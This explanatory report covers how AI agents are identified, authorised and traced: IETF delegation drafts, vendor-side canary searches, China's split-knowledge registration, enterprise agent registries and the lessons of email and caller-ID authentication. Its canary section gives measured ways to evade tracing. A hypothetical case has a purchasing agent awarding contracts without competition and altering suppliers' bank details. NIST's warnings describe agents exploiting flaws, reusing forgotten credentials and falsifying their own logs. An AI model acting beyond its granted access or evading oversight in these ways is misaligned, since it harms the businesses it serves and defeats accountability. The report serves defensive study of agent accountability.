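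This method is useful, but it needs a username, so it presumably doesn't help with agents that book as guests. A blocked abuser can also open another account. The ID doesn't include what the user authorised, so a hotel could recognise Ana's account without knowing about her $400 limit.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells such controls. It introduced hashed user IDs as part of Account Abuse Protection, which it offered to Bot Management Enterprise customers at no extra cost for a limited period. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) announced a dashboard that uses the IDs to investigate and block accounts. In the longer term, Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. Its post announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members.

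### Work at the IETF

The IETF has many proposals for agent delegation and no finished standard. Prakash reviewed several drafts as they stood in early 2026:

| Draft | What it adds | What it lacks, according to Prakash |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | A model that combines existing identity standards with OAuth | A completed section on security |
| WIMSE for AI agents | A credential that links an agent to its owner | Delegation over several hops |
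| Agentic JWT | Details about agents in ordinary signed tokens | A way for the holder to narrow a token without breaking the chain |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | A record of the agent and the original user as a request moves between services | Narrowing, and use between organisations with no shared server |
| SCIM for agents | A way to manage agent accounts from creation to removal | Authorisation while an agent is working |

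Prakash is promoting a rival protocol and gives it full marks in his own comparison, but Otsuka and colleagues also found the security sections of AIMS unfinished.

The OAuth working group has since taken up the underlying questions, holding a series of online meetings in September 2026 and scheduling more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group is examining whether some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. She cautions that some proposals are more developed than others, and that the group discussing a proposal does not mean it has accepted it.

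The IETF discussed agents again at its San Francisco meeting in November, in the OAuth group, in the WIMSE group on identities for running software, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them would mean for the people they act for.

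## Tracing unidentified agents and protecting anonymity

A delegation chain helps a hotel only if the agent presents one. Scammers have no reason to, and many honest operators have not adopted the protocols. If an agent with no signature or token makes hundreds of fake reservations, the hotel has a record of the requests, but their IP addresses may lead only to a rented server.

Honest users may also have good reasons not to tell every business who they are. Making every agent publicly identifiable would help the hotel but take away these users' privacy.

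### Planting a mark for the vendor to find

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace agents that carry no credentials. Many capable agents send what they read to a model hosted by a vendor, such as OpenAI or Google, which records each request against a customer account. The protocol connects the hotel's evidence to that account with a canary, a recognisable mark in material that the agent will read:

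1. The hotel reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts canaries where the agent will read them. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and set an alert that shows when the agent has read the canary.
3. The authority sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
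4. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the matches. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result to the authority.

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19. Any text works if it is long enough and unique within the time window, so a hotel could use an ordinary booking confirmation number. The vendor finds the string with a text search. This only works if the string reaches the model intact, and an agent that summarises pages may drop it. An operator who wants to avoid tracing can also have a program rewrite everything before the model sees it.

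A semantic canary is a property that survives rewording, such as a caller's anger or the subject and layout of a web page. Any one property appears in many sessions, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list. The vendor then uses a classifier, software trained to recognise each property, to look for sessions that contain most of the chosen ones. The authority chooses properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent less useful.

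For example, the list might contain 30 properties, of which the authority uses five and the vendor must find three. To escape, the operator has to remove at least three of the five without knowing which five the authority uses. Removing 15 of the 30 everywhere gives an even chance of escape, and removing 28 guarantees it.

### How well the search works

To test the protocol, the researchers generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations and rewrote one of the human's messages for each canary. They also added canaries to 10,000 real web pages. Finally, they had an agent running a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, try to break into 15 websites that were built for the test and had canaries in their pages.

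When nobody tried to evade the search, it recovered every code planted in the conversations and the hacking exercise. Web pages were harder because agents often process them before their model reads them. Even when another AI model extracted the page's content, visible codes in the best positions reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

For semantic canaries, the researchers planted five properties at a time. They tested one attack that reworded everything and another that used the full list of possible properties to replace each one it found:

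| Material | Matches required | Found, no attack | Found after rewording | Found after replacement | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercise | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Replacement worked best in conversations, where short messages express each property in only a few places, but it also damaged them. In a test with nine canaries per conversation, it doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. The vendor still found 84.7% of the conversations.

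An operator can also prevent tracing by discarding any input that contains suspiciously many properties from the list, but ordinary material contains these properties too. At the settings the researchers highlight, the operator would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary web pages, so a scammer would lose most of the people who replied.

The false matches are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If a vendor had 100,000 active sessions in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter test with nine canaries cut the rate in conversations to 0.2%, which would still produce 200 wrong matches. It also found only 79% of the marked conversations. A semantic match therefore needs other evidence to support it, whereas a random code can identify a single session.

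The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data to analyze, and the researchers did not control for length. They also used their own data rather than a vendor's logs.

### Where the trace ends

The vendor must keep the input, output, time, session and account for every request until the search is over, so it cannot search inputs that it deletes immediately. For semantic canaries, it also needs the text or the model's internal activations in a form the classifier can read.

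The search identifies the vendor's customer, who may not be the user. If Ana's agent service rents its model from another company, that company's logs lead to the agent service, which must then check its own records to find Ana.

The protocol covers open models that operators rent from hosting companies, but it cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware, because no vendor has a log. In those cases, investigators have to use ordinary evidence, such as payments and server records. The researchers accept that this works for individual incidents but argue that it is too slow for large numbers of them.

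They also point out that serious attackers have relied on vendors' models. One person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But an attacker who expects canary searches has a new reason to run a model privately, so the protocol would probably catch fewer future attackers than past cases suggest.

### Splitting an identity between two agencies

An alternative is to register the person behind an agent in advance but hide their name from businesses. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system that does this through what they call split-knowledge binding. They wrote before its launch, and they are not independent, because the lead author runs a company that helped develop the system and owns part of the business that operates it.

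If Ana used this system, she would register her agent as follows:

1. Ana opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks her identity and her face.
2. The ministry's service confirms to SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her. Any other organisation would get a different number.
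3. Ana registers her agent's public key with SIC, which issues a credential stating that a verified person is behind the agent. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
4. The agent proves that it has the credential whenever a service requires this, and the service keeps the proof.

The ministry can connect the reference number to Ana but has no record of her agent. SIC can connect the number to the agent but does not know her name. The hotel sees only the agent's public address, which comes from the national internet registry, CNNIC.

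To trace the agent, a legal authority first orders SIC to hand over the reference number. It then orders the ministry to say whose number it is, so only the authority ever has both pieces of information.

The law is supposed to prevent improper traces, but no technical control does. Nobody has to tell Ana that a trace has taken place. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace. The ministry also runs China's police, so when the police conduct the trace, their own ministry already holds half of the information. The separation is therefore weaker than He and colleagues suggest.

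The system can also identify the wrong person. Someone can pay or force another person to register, and one identity check can cover any number of agents. If sub-agents share their parent's key, a trace cannot show which agent acted.

### What official Chinese sources confirm

*国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (公安部, 2025) supports part of this account. This order from the Ministry of Public Security and five other departments governs the identity service and makes its use voluntary for both people and platforms. People receive an "internet code" (the translation in Wang's *New measure to ensure online safety*, 2025) that contains no readable identity information. When a platform only needs to verify someone, the service may give it only the result.

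He and colleagues write that only specially authorised government agencies can obtain a real identity. But under Article 8 of the order, a platform can also obtain identity details if the law requires it to hold them and the user consents.

The order does not mention AI agents, reference numbers specific to each organisation, or a procedure for tracing, so the evidence for those is the builders' own description. The order requires the service to delete personal information when a user asks, but He and colleagues don't say whether someone could use this rule to escape a trace.

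They expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026, but reports from that period and shortly afterwards describe other schemes:

- In July, 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, covered new national standards for connecting agents and the issue of more than 2,000 traceable agent identity codes.
- In September, 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), from Xiamen's daily newspaper, described a trial identity network in that city, following one in Beijing. A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is involved.
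- In October, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) covered a platform from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud that relies on domain names, certificates and tamper-resistant logs.

None of the three reports mentions SIC or the ministry's identity service. China therefore has several agent identity schemes, and the 2,000 codes should not be counted as uses of split-knowledge binding.

### Intermediaries and personhood credentials

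A single trusted intermediary could offer much of the same privacy. Ana's identity provider could keep her name from the hotel, disclose it only under agreed conditions, and give each business a different number for her.

Splitting the information between two agencies also protects against misuse by an intermediary that would otherwise hold all of it. A thief or corrupt employee with access to one agency's records gets only half of the link, and a proper trace leaves records at both agencies. But an intermediary may be better for victims, because its contract could require it to name a customer or pay compensation. Under the Chinese design, a cheated hotel can learn who was responsible only by persuading the authorities to act.

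He and colleagues concede that cryptography could prevent abuse better than their system does. In a threshold scheme, nobody can recover an identity unless a minimum number of key holders cooperate. They argue that such a scheme would be difficult to run nationally and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. They also consider digital wallets, which let users choose what to reveal, but a user whose agent has caused harm could choose to reveal nothing.

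Personhood credentials protect anonymity more strongly. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Personhood Credentials* to let people prove they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and the issuer and websites cannot link the pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if they cooperate. Someone could use such a credential to vouch for an agent.

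The hotel could then ban the pseudonym behind the fake bookings, and the same person could not easily return with a new one. He and colleagues admit that businesses cannot keep a banned person out in their system, because that person can register another agent. But personhood credentials would not help the hotel recover money, because nobody could tell it whom to sue.

| Design | Harms it can trace | Harms it cannot trace |
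|---|---|---|
| Canary search | Scams, spam or intrusions by an agent that reads a canary and uses a cooperating vendor | Anything done by an agent on private hardware, or by one that read nothing distinctive |
| Split-knowledge binding | Fraud or broken agreements where a registered agent proved its credential or signed its actions | Harm by unregistered agents, or by someone hiding behind another person's registration |
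| Single intermediary | Harm by agents it has registered, if it kept accurate records | Harm by agents registered nowhere or under a false identity |
| Personhood credentials | Repeated abuse of one service, but only to a pseudonym | Any harm where the victim needs the person's name |

### Surveillance, speech and weak legal process

An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview that their employer must not find out about. She worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents will let services combine such details. She also notes that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

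The Chinese design prevents only some of this. An agent has the same public address everywhere, so services that share records can build a profile of it, and its activities may reveal who its user is. SIC can also link all of one person's agents. He et al. note that a separate reference number for each agent would prevent this linking but would make it harder to trace agents and cancel their credentials.

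Whistleblowers face a more serious risk. If an employee uses an agent to send documents to a journalist, split-knowledge binding can hide the employee's identity from the employer but not from a state that can compel both agencies to disclose what they know. SIC can also cut off all of a person's agents at the request of authorised government bodies, and the rules for appeals are not settled.

Canary searches could also expose whistleblowers. An employer could put a unique phrase in a confidential file and ask vendors whose agent had read it. The researchers say vendors should accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, keep records of them, and review matches before acting. These safeguards help only if the rules on who counts as an authority are strict. The proposal counts companies' abuse teams as authorities, as well as the police, so it does not require a court order for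 every search.

He and colleagues answer the surveillance objection by arguing that registration is currently voluntary and that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent provides immunity. They acknowledge that registration becomes harder to avoid as more services require it, and that a power meant for serious crime can be extended to minor offences. To limit this, they recommend independent oversight, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics on traces.

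By their own test, nobody should deploy such a system where courts cannot restrain the authorities that trace agents. They decline to judge whether China meets it. Their argument about immunity is strong for fraud and contracts but much weaker for reading and speech.

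## How organisations manage the identities of their own agents

A company rarely needs to keep its own agents anonymous. It controls the systems they work on, so it can refuse access to unregistered agents. But many companies run agents on shared keys or under an employee's login, which makes it hard to tell which agent did something and who asked for it.

### Non-human identities

Companies use the term "non-human identity" for an account or credential that belongs to software instead of a person. One example is a service account, which might let a backup program log in to a database every night. Another is an API key, a secret string that a program presents when it uses a service. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which found 144 for every human identity. The count covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't show how many agents companies have.

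An AI agent is also a program, but it fits this category badly because it chooses its actions as it works. The backup program does the same thing every night, so an administrator can work out in advance what access it needs. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent may try several routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. Even an agent with narrow permissions may exploit a security flaw or find an old credential that still works.

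An agent may also run for only a few minutes and act for several parties within one task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out. If ten employees use it through one service account, the account name doesn't show who asked for what.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". The evidence is scattered across chats, prompt fragments and tool logs. No one in the company has been named as the agent's sponsor, the person who answers for it.

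### One agent from registration to removal

NIST argues that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. The companies share credentials, use keys that stay valid for too long, give agents too much access, run them under employees' local accounts and ask people to approve too much. Many of the remedies for these problems already exist.

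Suppose that the hotel from the earlier examples uses an agent to reorder towels and soap. Its entry in the hotel's registry of agents might look like this:

```
agent:            purchasing-07
task:             reorder towels and toiletries
sponsor:          Ruth Bell, purchasing manager
executive:        finance director
operating mode:   alone up to $500 per order,
                  with approval above that
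risk tier:        medium
may use:          stock database (read)
                  ordering system (create orders)
MCP servers:      stock, ordering
credential life:  15 minutes
next review:      1 March 2027
status:           active
```

Most of these fields come from a design by ABT Labs, in which an agent without a registry entry gets no credentials. That rule doesn't stop an unregistered agent from using existing credentials, such as a password an employee has given it, so the hotel also has to search its computers for unregistered agents.

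Ruth Bell is the agent's sponsor, but she isn't necessarily its user. The night manager might ask it for more towels, for example. The hotel therefore needs to record the names of both the sponsor and the user. If Bell leaves, somebody must take over as sponsor. SpruceID, which commented on NIST's plans, wants every agent's authority to be traceable to a responsible legal person.

When the night manager makes the request, the hotel's software starts a new instance of the agent and gets it a credential. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a "broker" that issues such credentials. The software sends the broker the task's requirements, and the broker checks them against a ceiling, the most that the application may ever grant, before issuing a token for that task alone. Each instance also gets its own cryptographic identity, so the hotel can distinguish two instances of purchasing-07 running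 at the same time.

A long-lived API key would be easier to set up, but NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. A token that expires after 15 minutes limits the damage if it leaks. The hotel can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which makes the sender prove that it holds a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

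The token should grant only the access that the task needs, a principle called least privilege. Purchasing-07 can create orders but can't edit suppliers' bank details, a restriction that would have prevented the worst part of Bradshaw's incident. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows permissions this detailed. But least privilege is difficult to apply when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and it doesn't prevent bad judgement within the permissions granted. The agent could order 45 towels when the hotel needs 20 and still stay below $500.

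Orders above $500 go to Bell for approval. This works only if such orders are rare, because people stop reading requests that come often. NIST notes that attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until somebody accepts one. Some developers of AI models are working on "flight plans", which let a person approve a set of actions in advance. Requests for human input can also be dangerous, because an agent might use one to ask for a password. The specification for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, warns against using its version of these requests to ask for sensitive information.

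The hotel then logs what the agent did:

```
02:14:09  purchasing-07, instance 5f3c
          asked by:  D. Cole, night manager
          action:    order 88213, 40 towels, $410
          decision:  allowed, below $500 limit
```

If the agent had used Cole's account, the log would have shown only that Cole ordered towels. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* lists this problem as one of four gaps in current practice. It is especially common with agents that run on an employee's computer. NIST recommends running such agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. The log should also come from the ordering system or another program outside the agent, since a hijacked agent could falsify a log it wrote itself.

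At each review, Bell checks whether purchasing-07 still needs its access. When the hotel retires the agent, it must cancel every credential and remove the agent's accounts, because another agent might find and use a forgotten credential. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for managing accounts across several systems, could automate much of this. Removing the agent doesn't cancel its towel orders. That would require separate undo tools.

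### Products that do parts of this

Many companies sell software for managing agents' identities. Agent Security Index's directory *Agent identity & authorization*, last updated on 17 November 2026, lists 16 products, two of which are open source or have an open-source edition.

Aembit and BeyondTrust use different designs. Aembit controls access to the services an agent uses and keeps the credentials for those services out of the agent, so a hijacked agent can't reveal them. Since October it has also covered personal agents that act for employees. Each agent gets an identity tied to the employee, but the company can revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out.

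BeyondTrust runs on the same computers as the agents. It looks for agents and MCP servers, distinguishes an agent's actions from the human user's, and applies the company's rules before an agent acts. It can also require human approval for risky steps. It suits agents that employees install themselves, whereas Aembit suits agents that need access to many services. The directory lists its own lab results for both products as "pending", so these descriptions cover only what the products are designed to do.

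Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no product covers the whole life cycle. Some products register agents and assign policies to them, while others issue or check credentials. The products use incompatible credential formats, so a hotel that buys several may struggle to connect an agent's registry entry to what the agent later did.

### How many companies give agents their own identities

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. They write that the rest run agents on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. About a third of organisations would then use inherited credentials, but only if both percentages come from one question that allowed a single answer. Otsuka and colleagues don't describe the sample or say who paid for the research where they give these figures, so it's hard to know which organisations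 the percentages represent.

Okta, which sells identity software, has probably used the same result. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026), Okta's March plan for securing agents cited data showing that 88% of organisations had suspected or confirmed security incidents involving agents, while only 22% treated agents as having identities. Okta released a product for managing agents the following month.

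These numbers don't show that identities prevent incidents. If both percentages describe the same organisations, at least 10% of them, nearly half of the 22%, gave agents identities and still reported an incident. A useful survey would compare incident rates between organisations that give agents identities and those that don't, and would count confirmed and suspected incidents separately.

Much of the other commentary also comes from companies with something to sell. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) covers an event held by SailPoint, an identity company, where speakers recommended that every agent have a human owner. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, a Cisco executive says companies "hire agents in minutes" without the checks they make on new staff.

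The vendors are probably right about the general pattern. NIST, which doesn't sell identity software, also says that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. But its post draws on public comments and discussions with the industry, so it isn't wholly independent of the vendors and can't confirm their percentages.

### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out the idea in February. The project would cover five areas:

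- identifying agents and distinguishing them from people
- deciding what they may access
- linking them to the users who delegate to them
- logging their actions
- tracking the prompts and data that influence those actions

Possible test cases include office assistants, security agents and agents that write and release software. The intended result is a practice guide with working examples, which would help the hotel more than another list of principles.

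In their paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task. SpruceID answers that the identity should last and belong to the organisation, while the permissions should be temporary. The purchasing agent works this way, with one registry entry and a new token for each order. Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions. This is harder to answer because an agent's stated intention may not match what it does.

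The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a NIST talk from 10 November. Companies and other groups gave similar advice when NIST separately asked about securing agents. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) finds support for unique credentials, narrow permissions and very fast revocation. It also finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

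The August post prescribes much of the same design. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates it. Credentials should be short-lived, narrow and valid only for the intended service, and permissions should narrow with each delegation. NIST followed it on 27 October with another post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

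The demonstration is still at the planning stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") in place of "AI". It has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, and NCCoE invites further comments on a rolling basis.

### When the agent leaves the company's systems

When the hotel's towel supplier receives an order, it can't look up purchasing-07, the agent's sponsor or its $500 limit in the hotel's registry. The hotel shouldn't publish the whole entry, because that would show an attacker which systems the agent can reach. The supplier mainly needs to know that the hotel takes responsibility for the order.

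Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of the first stage of the NCCoE project, though later stages could cover public-facing and individual agents. Those are harder to manage because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not notice it if the customer has given it a password. Even within the US government, agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

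Workload identity could help to bridge this gap. A workload is a running program, and the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving each one a short-lived identity. It works roughly as follows:

1. The purchasing agent's program starts and asks an identity service for a credential.
2. The service checks facts about the program, such as which machine and cloud account it is running on. This check is called attestation.
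3. If the facts match the hotel's records, the service issues a signed certificate or token that names the program.
4. The program presents this credential to the ordering system, which checks the signature.

The hotel doesn't have to store a permanent password in the agent's files. SPIFFE is also relatively mature. Otsuka and colleagues assess ten standards and guidelines for agent identity and rate only one entry as ready for production, the one covering SPIFFE and the IETF's related WIMSE work. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used product for storing credentials, has added support for SPIFFE.

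To check the same credential, the supplier would need the public key of the hotel's identity service and a reason to trust that service. WIMSE is extending workload identity across separate systems, but a common format can't give the supplier a reason to trust the hotel's service. In a comment on NIST's post, someone from Hushmesh, a security company, points out that anyone who relies on an outside agent also relies on the keys, staff and policies of the company running it.

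A workload identity also doesn't include a spending limit, so the supplier would still need a delegation token or a signed order.

The hotel could instead keep its workload identities private. A gateway on its network would check the agent's SPIFFE credential and sign the outgoing order with the hotel's published Web Bot Auth key. The supplier would see a request from the hotel. If the supplier later disputed order 88213, the hotel could use its log to trace the order to the instance, the night manager and Ruth Bell. The supplier would have to rely on the hotel to keep that log and answer honestly.

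## What email authentication, caller ID and web certificates teach about identifying agents

Like the towel supplier, people who receive an email or a phone call, or who open a web page, have to decide whether a stranger is who they claim to be. The systems that help them decide have run for years on a huge scale, so they show how adoption and abuse turn out in practice, which no agent protocol is old enough to do.

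### Email

The sender of an email writes the "From" address, just as the sender of a web request writes the user-agent string. A scammer can therefore write to Ana from what looks like her hotel's address and ask for her card number. Three standards help her mail provider detect this, using records that the hotel publishes in DNS:

```
hotel.example
    "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
k1._domainkey.hotel.example
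    "v=DKIM1; p=MIIB...AB"
_dmarc.hotel.example
    "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@hotel.example"
```

The first record, for the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, and `-all` means that no others may. The second contains a public key for DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The hotel's mail server signs each message, and the receiver uses the key to check the signature.

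Neither standard checks the address that Ana sees. A scammer can pass both with their own domain, attacker.example, and still put the hotel's address in the "From" line. DMARC, which uses the third record, does check that address. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies that a message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" address. The hotel can decide whether a subdomain such as mail.hotel.example counts as a match.

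The hotel uses the `p` value to ask receivers to do nothing special with messages that fail (`none`), treat them as suspicious (`quarantine`) or refuse them (`reject`). Receivers don't have to comply. They can also send reports to the `rua` address, which help the hotel find impostors and mistakes in its own setup.

A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. As Herr and Levine point out, it doesn't show that the message is safe or the owner honest. A scammer who registers hote1.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can pass every check. Some genuine messages also fail, either because the server that forwards Ana's mail to another account isn't on the hotel's list or because a mailing list adds a footer that breaks the DKIM signature.

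Voluntary adoption of email authentication was slow. DMARC appeared in 2012, but EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on only 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF, which is older and simpler, on 56.5% of 12 million domains.

Adoption was much faster where somebody required it. In 2017, the US government gave federal agencies a year to adopt all three standards and move to the `reject` policy. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), the share of agency domains with DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months.

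Google and Yahoo had no such authority over senders, but they run the mailboxes that senders want to reach. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication. Both companies introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in 2024. The *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies Google's rules to anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and since November 2025 Google has been rejecting more of the mail that breaks them.

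Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures that unauthenticated mail fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in the first year. These figures don't measure fraud. A spammer who sets up authentication for their own domain is no longer counted, even if they send just as much spam.

EasyDMARC's figure for DMARC records rose from 47.7% in 2025 to 52.1% in 2026, but many of these records do very little. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) examined a list of the million most popular domains in July and found DMARC records on 458,467 of them. Only about 215,000 of the million, or 46.9% of those with records, had a policy requesting that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. The most common record, `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, requests no action and gives no address for reports.

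Berezin thinks many bulk senders stopped at having a DMARC record because Google and Yahoo didn't require them to enforce it. The rule for federal agencies required `reject`. Some companies enforce DMARC without any such rule, though. EasyDMARC found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, enforce it. Large companies presumably have more to lose from impersonation and more staff to fix problems with genuine mail that fails the check.

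An agent operator that signed every request could publish a policy record asking websites to refuse unsigned requests that use its agent's name. Google couldn't do this yet, because it signs only some of its agents' requests. A bank that runs no agents could state that in a record. Many domains already publish a similar record for email. *Lazy Gatekeepers* found that, among domains with an SPF record but no server for incoming mail, about half forbid all sending.

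A booking site can't demand proof of identity from every visitor, as Gmail can from every bulk sender, without turning away its human customers. Every ordinary email includes a sender's domain for Gmail to check, but most web requests don't identify an operator.

DMARC's history also suggests that Web Bot Auth's draft status need not hold back its adoption. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) reports that the IETF moved DMARC to its Standards Track only in May 2026. Google and Yahoo had begun to require it more than two years earlier.

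### Phone calls

Phone scammers can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. STIR/SHAKEN, the US system against spoofing, relies on phone companies to vouch for their customers. Suppose the hotel calls Ana:

1. The hotel's phone company considers what it knows about the hotel and its right to use the number.
2. It gives the call an "attestation level" of A, B or C, and signs a short record that includes the level and the hotel's number.
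3. The record travels with the call to Ana's phone company, which fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. Ana's company uses the result, along with other evidence, to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, sets out the criteria for each level in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The robocall rates below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software.

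| Level | What the signing company claims | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the criteria for A or B | 7.8% |

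A call with a C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A, so the levels contain some information. But an A is a poor guarantee that a call isn't a robocall. About 34% of all calls in TransNexus' data arrived with an A and only 8% with a C, so the two groups contained similar numbers of robocalls. The ten companies with the highest robocall rates gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

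The FCC cites several other signs of misuse. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association and others examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large businesses, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers.

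These failures have two main causes. First, phone companies grade the calls of their own paying customers, and the standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. Second, many phone companies sell their service through resellers, so the company that signs a call may know the reseller but not the caller.

Agent operators would have both problems if they graded their own users. A company that rents its agent service to other businesses may know those businesses but not the person who gave an agent its task. An operator should distinguish between what it has checked itself and what a customer has told it, because an A grade that covers both is hard to interpret.

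The signature on a false attestation still identifies the company that made it, but this deters misuse only if somebody acts on the evidence. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body that governs the system, can revoke a company's authority to sign calls. But it told the FCC that it had permanently revoked this authority on its own initiative only when companies failed to pay fees or supply the revenue data used to calculate them. Some other companies fixed their violations and kept or regained their authority.

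STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) defends the industry-led model and describes its response to government action that year as quick and appropriate. The FCC considers the current process too formal and perhaps too forgiving. It has proposed checking companies more strictly before they can sign calls and permanently removing those that break the rules. It also enforces some rules itself. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November the FCC cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace illegal calls.

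Even a legal mandate has not produced full coverage. The FCC (2020) had planned to require STIR/SHAKEN if major phone companies did not adopt it voluntarily by the end of 2019, and Congress then told the FCC to require it. The rule set a deadline of 30 June 2021 but covered only the parts of networks that use internet technology. More than five years later, 54.8% of calls in TransNexus' data arrive signed, the highest share it has recorded.

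Older equipment causes much of the gap, because a call loses its signature if any part of its route uses non-internet technology. Large companies have mostly replaced such equipment. TNS (2025), which sells call-analysis services, found that 84% of calls between the largest US providers were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, but a much smaller share elsewhere. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion that some signers send calls through older networks to remove their own names.

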